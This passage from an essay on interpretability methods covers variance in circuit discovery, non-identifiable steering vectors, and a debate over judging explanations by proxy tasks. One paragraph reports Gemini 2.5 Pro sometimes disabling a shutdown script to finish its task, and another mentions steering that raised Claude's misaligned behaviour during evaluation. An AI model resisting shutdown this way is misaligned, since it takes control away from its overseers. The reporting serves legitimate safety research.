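Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the indirect effect through a single connection varies between prompts. For the connections in GPT-2 small, they patched in the value from a corrupted prompt and computed the exact change in the model's score. Across prompts, the standard deviation of this change was often close to half the mean, so the exact effect on one prompt is a poor guide to the effect on another. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.5, a single prompt could easily give 0.5 or 1.5, while the average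 of 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 0.05.

An average can hide differences between inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching for them separately. Suppose a connection has an effect of 1 on one template and 0 on another. The average effect of 0.5 is wrong for both, and one run on each template would be more informative than the average of a thousand runs on a mixture. Which evidence is better depends on the inputs and on how much the effect varies, and the rung doesn't specify either of these.

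Results on the same rung can also differ greatly in reliability. Most circuit searches save time by estimating the effects of edits from gradients, which measure the response to very small changes. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts for such a search 100 times, any two of the resulting circuits shared on average 56 per cent of their combined connections. Changing the search settings made an even larger difference. For one Llama model, on the task of naming a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections. Their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared three connections. Yet the first circuit differed from the full model on 19 per cent of inputs and the second on 20 per cent, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either.

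Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if this overlap averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. They caution that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally valid, because some of it may come from small samples or the gradient estimates.

### The right rung without a unique answer

Better estimates would not always narrow the possible explanations to one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they used patching to search for circuits three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

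The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences may not mean that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism. Connections found for only one band also improved performance on the others, and in the four larger models the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits.

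To check that the method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In those models the circuits differed in function as well as in structure. In the Pythia models, the tests could have missed an accuracy advantage of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points, or differences at particular positions in the text.

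The same study found that accuracy depended heavily on which connections the test left in place. A researcher can keep only the connections that the search selected, or every outgoing connection of the components involved. Keeping every outgoing connection raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Both tests are interventions, so they can't be distinguished by their rung on the ladder.

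Steering has a similar ambiguity. Adding a vector v to the activations with strength α changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how each score changes with small changes in the activations. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect. In the copy network, the effects are exactly the same because the output doesn't depend on b. Adding (1, 5) to the pair (a, b) changes the output as much as adding (1, 0), so successful steering with (1, 5) is not evidence that b matters.

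Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* to claim that steering experiments can't single out one direction for a trait such as politeness. In two language models, adding random perpendicular directions to a steering vector changed the measured traits by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. For sentiment in the Llama model, vectors from two extraction methods pointed in partly opposite directions, yet their results differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

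That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that hardly change sentiment would also give similar results. The proof is limited too, because it relies on the approximation for small changes. J also varies with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on the later layers' output for one prompt may have an effect for another. The general point still holds wherever some direction has no effect at all on that output.

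Joshi and colleagues accept that evidence on the right rung may not be enough, because it can still fit several explanations. They call this an identification gap and list it separately from a rung mismatch. A reader who sees only the rung could easily miss this gap.

### Judging explanations by what they achieve

Researchers could also judge an explanation by what it lets them do. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now measures progress on proxy tasks, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a more distant safety goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to that goal.

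The team argues mainly from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could rebuild the activations, but found it hard to say how much a somewhat lower error mattered. It learned more from tests on tasks. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built from a few such features would hold up better on new kinds of data, and this proved largely false.

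In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They could test their explanation by editing the prompt, without looking at activations.

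Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They too cite classifiers that were built from sparse autoencoder features and failed on new data. They think the training data had not determined which features would generalise, and that a theory of identifiability would have let researchers predict the failure.

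The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still do well on a benchmark, and it advises researchers to test on different data. Joshi and colleagues grant that extensive testing partly answers their concern, and that they have yet to validate their own framework by predicting failures in advance. They also accept that some tasks don't require a unique explanation. For steering the copy network, (1, 0) and (1, 5) work equally well, so there is no need to choose between them.

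Their reply has more force when success on the task is ambiguous. In Google DeepMind's leading example, the Anthropic evaluation described earlier, steering against awareness of being tested raised Claude's rate of misaligned behaviour. A vector that just made the model behave worse would also have raised the rate. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the main difficulty in such work is ruling out side effects of the intervention. Although steering is an intervention, the higher rate fits both explanations, so ruling one out takes a further experiment whose result would differ between them, such as steering with unrelated vectors of the same size.

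### Describing the experiment instead

A report could describe what the researcher did instead of naming a rung. The differing results in each row below are on the same rung.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The variables, and how the researcher set them | Setting a + b to 1 in the copy network gives 0 or 1, depending on which unit is on |
| The inputs | In the XOR network, the average effect of b was +0.6 in one population and −0.6 in another |
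| The states reached | An edit outside the natural range can give the expected answer through a path that ordinary runs don't use |
| What stayed fixed | Ablating a main unit changes the output only if its backup stays off |
| The rival explanations excluded | "Y = a" and "Y = x1" agree until somebody edits a |

Suppose a researcher flips b on all four inputs of the XOR network, leaves a alone, and finds that the output changes every time. "Interventional evidence that b matters" is a correct summary. A fuller summary would say that the experiment covered every input, that each resulting pair of values for a and b also occurs naturally, that x1 and a kept their original values, and that the results rule out the copy network. A reader could then see that nobody has edited a yet, so the output might still depend on x1 directly. Ruling that out requires another experiment on the same rung.

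The checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors already includes much of this. Three of its seven items concern rungs. The other four cover what quantity the researchers measured, which alternatives remain, what they varied, and where the claim applies. Adding the states reached and the values held fixed to the checklist would address most of the cases above. The rung would still be a useful first check on whether the researchers edited anything or only recorded it, which is where the survey found its largest gaps.

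The fuller description is harder to audit. The models in the survey agreed fairly well on a method's rung, but Lin and Liu's two coders disagreed on 43 per cent of the papers when judging whether the authors had disclosed their assumptions. Lin and Liu also discuss the worry that authors would fill such sections with boilerplate. Specific predictions offer some protection against that, because anyone with the same weights and inputs can repeat the edit and check whether the stated result occurs.
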